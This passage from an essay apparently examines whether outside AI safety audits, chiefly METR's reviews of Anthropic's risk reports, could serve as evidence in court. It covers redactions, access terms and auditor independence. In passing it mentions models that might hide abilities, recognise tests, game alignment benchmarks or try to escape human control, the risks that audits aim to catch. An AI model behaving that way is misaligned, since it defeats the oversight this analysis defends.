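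The argument about misalignment has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't yet know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

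Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, as the voice match and the door camera are, but these four lines of evidence overlap. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if its tests would have exposed a problem in those models, so it depends partly on the same kind of testing as the fourth line. The report does list among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities and may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

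Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

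The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

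These conclusions are consistent. A bank may be safe from a dishonest clerk because he has no key to the vault, but that isn't evidence of his honesty, and the safety ends when somebody gives him a key. Similarly, METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence about the more capable models Anthropic has released since. If the company were sued over a newer model, it could not fairly tell a court that METR had found its models safe.

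A court could give the criticisms more weight than the agreement. Anthropic had the power to block the criticisms but let them stand, and a reviewer needs less access to find a gap in an argument than to confirm that its conclusion is true. Earlier reviews also found gaps. In March, METR (2026) doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because models might recognise them as tests. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to publish a revised version.

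### More access, more redactions

METR saw much more for its next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

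In October, outsiders could read METR's full reasoning about a small amount of evidence. METR had much more evidence in November, but outsiders could not check most of what mattered. If people can reasonably interpret the hidden material differently, a tribunal that accepts METR's conclusion is trusting METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how one of the three claims can hold without the others. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing a threshold bears on whether the company kept its own commitments, which is the second kind of claim. A tribunal could not find a breach solely because METR considered a crossing plausible. It would also have to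 establish which version of the threshold applied, because Anthropic had updated it since the previous risk report.

Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may simply have trained its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Publication would also help a court, because the other side's expert could challenge the reasoning without first winning a dispute over disclosure.

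### The six tests applied to an audit

A court could put to an auditor the same questions that the interpreters' panel has to ask about the voice matcher.

| Test | What would satisfy it | What current audits provide |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Hashes and saved copies showing which model version, settings and logs the auditor examined | Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's account. The DNA reports name the software version but often describe the samples vaguely. |
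| Working order | Checks that each test ran on the right model, with the right tools and connections | Often the developer's word, although Anthropic has overlooked both an unintended internet connection and a gap in a classifier |
| Validation | A detection rate measured with planted faults that the auditor did not know about | A few experiments, such as the one with the hidden objective. The DNA reports mostly set no standard for failure. |
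| Access | Inspection of the underlying evidence by the other side's expert, under a court order if necessary | Published reports with redactions, and very few DNA audits in the public repository |
| Explanation | Reasons that connect the evidence to the conclusion | METR's October review gives reasons. A summary of a New York hiring audit may contain little beyond ratios. |
| Weight | A statement of which claim the audit supports, for which version and date, and how sure the auditor is | METR dates and qualifies its conclusions. "As expected" in a DNA report gives a court almost nothing to weigh. |

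How well an audit must pass each test depends on what it is being used to prove. If an auditor finds an email in which a manager cancels a safety test, the court needs to know that the email is genuine and that the safety test was required. The detection rate of the auditor's other methods hardly matters. But a company that wants to prove its system safe has to meet the validation test, because its case depends on whether the auditor missed any faults.

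### Who gets in, and on whose terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. They work in Anthropic's offices on equipment Anthropic provides.

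The terms are better than those of the October review. Dmytro Sizov (2026) explains in a Ukrainian news report on the agreement that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This would help in court, because a judge could look first at the redactions METR disputes.

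Developers object to wider access mainly on grounds of secrecy and security. Anthropic says that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional person or organisation with access to a model's internals is also another possible route for theft. These are good reasons to control how auditors work, but weaker reasons to keep them out. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to examine a model's internals and training records, and that they can do so on the company's premises or through secure interfaces.

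A court can also let the other side's expert read redacted evidence under a protective order. If a company offers an audit in its defence and refuses even this, it seems right for the court to give the audit very little weight. The same reasoning does not apply to an outside critic without the company's access, because she cannot release evidence she does not hold.

Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it has appointed Accenture as an evaluator, and the consulting firm announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. A lawyer would ask Accenture's evaluators about that partnership.

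Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the work. He also thinks METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

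The complaint about social ties is fair. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but they could still affect what METR chooses to investigate, in ways readers cannot see. The complaint about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot end its examiners' access when it dislikes their findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, adds that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

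*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they give, from short reviews that rely largely on information the company supplies to continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception. Grades would at least stop a company from presenting a review of its own report as a full inspection.

The EU's Digital Services Act already has firmer rules for auditors of very large online platforms. A platform must give its auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months, and must promise not to do so for the next twelve. The platform still chooses and pays its auditors, so they still have an incentive to please it. But they have a legal right to see the evidence, while METR's access to Anthropic depends on an agreement with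 the company.
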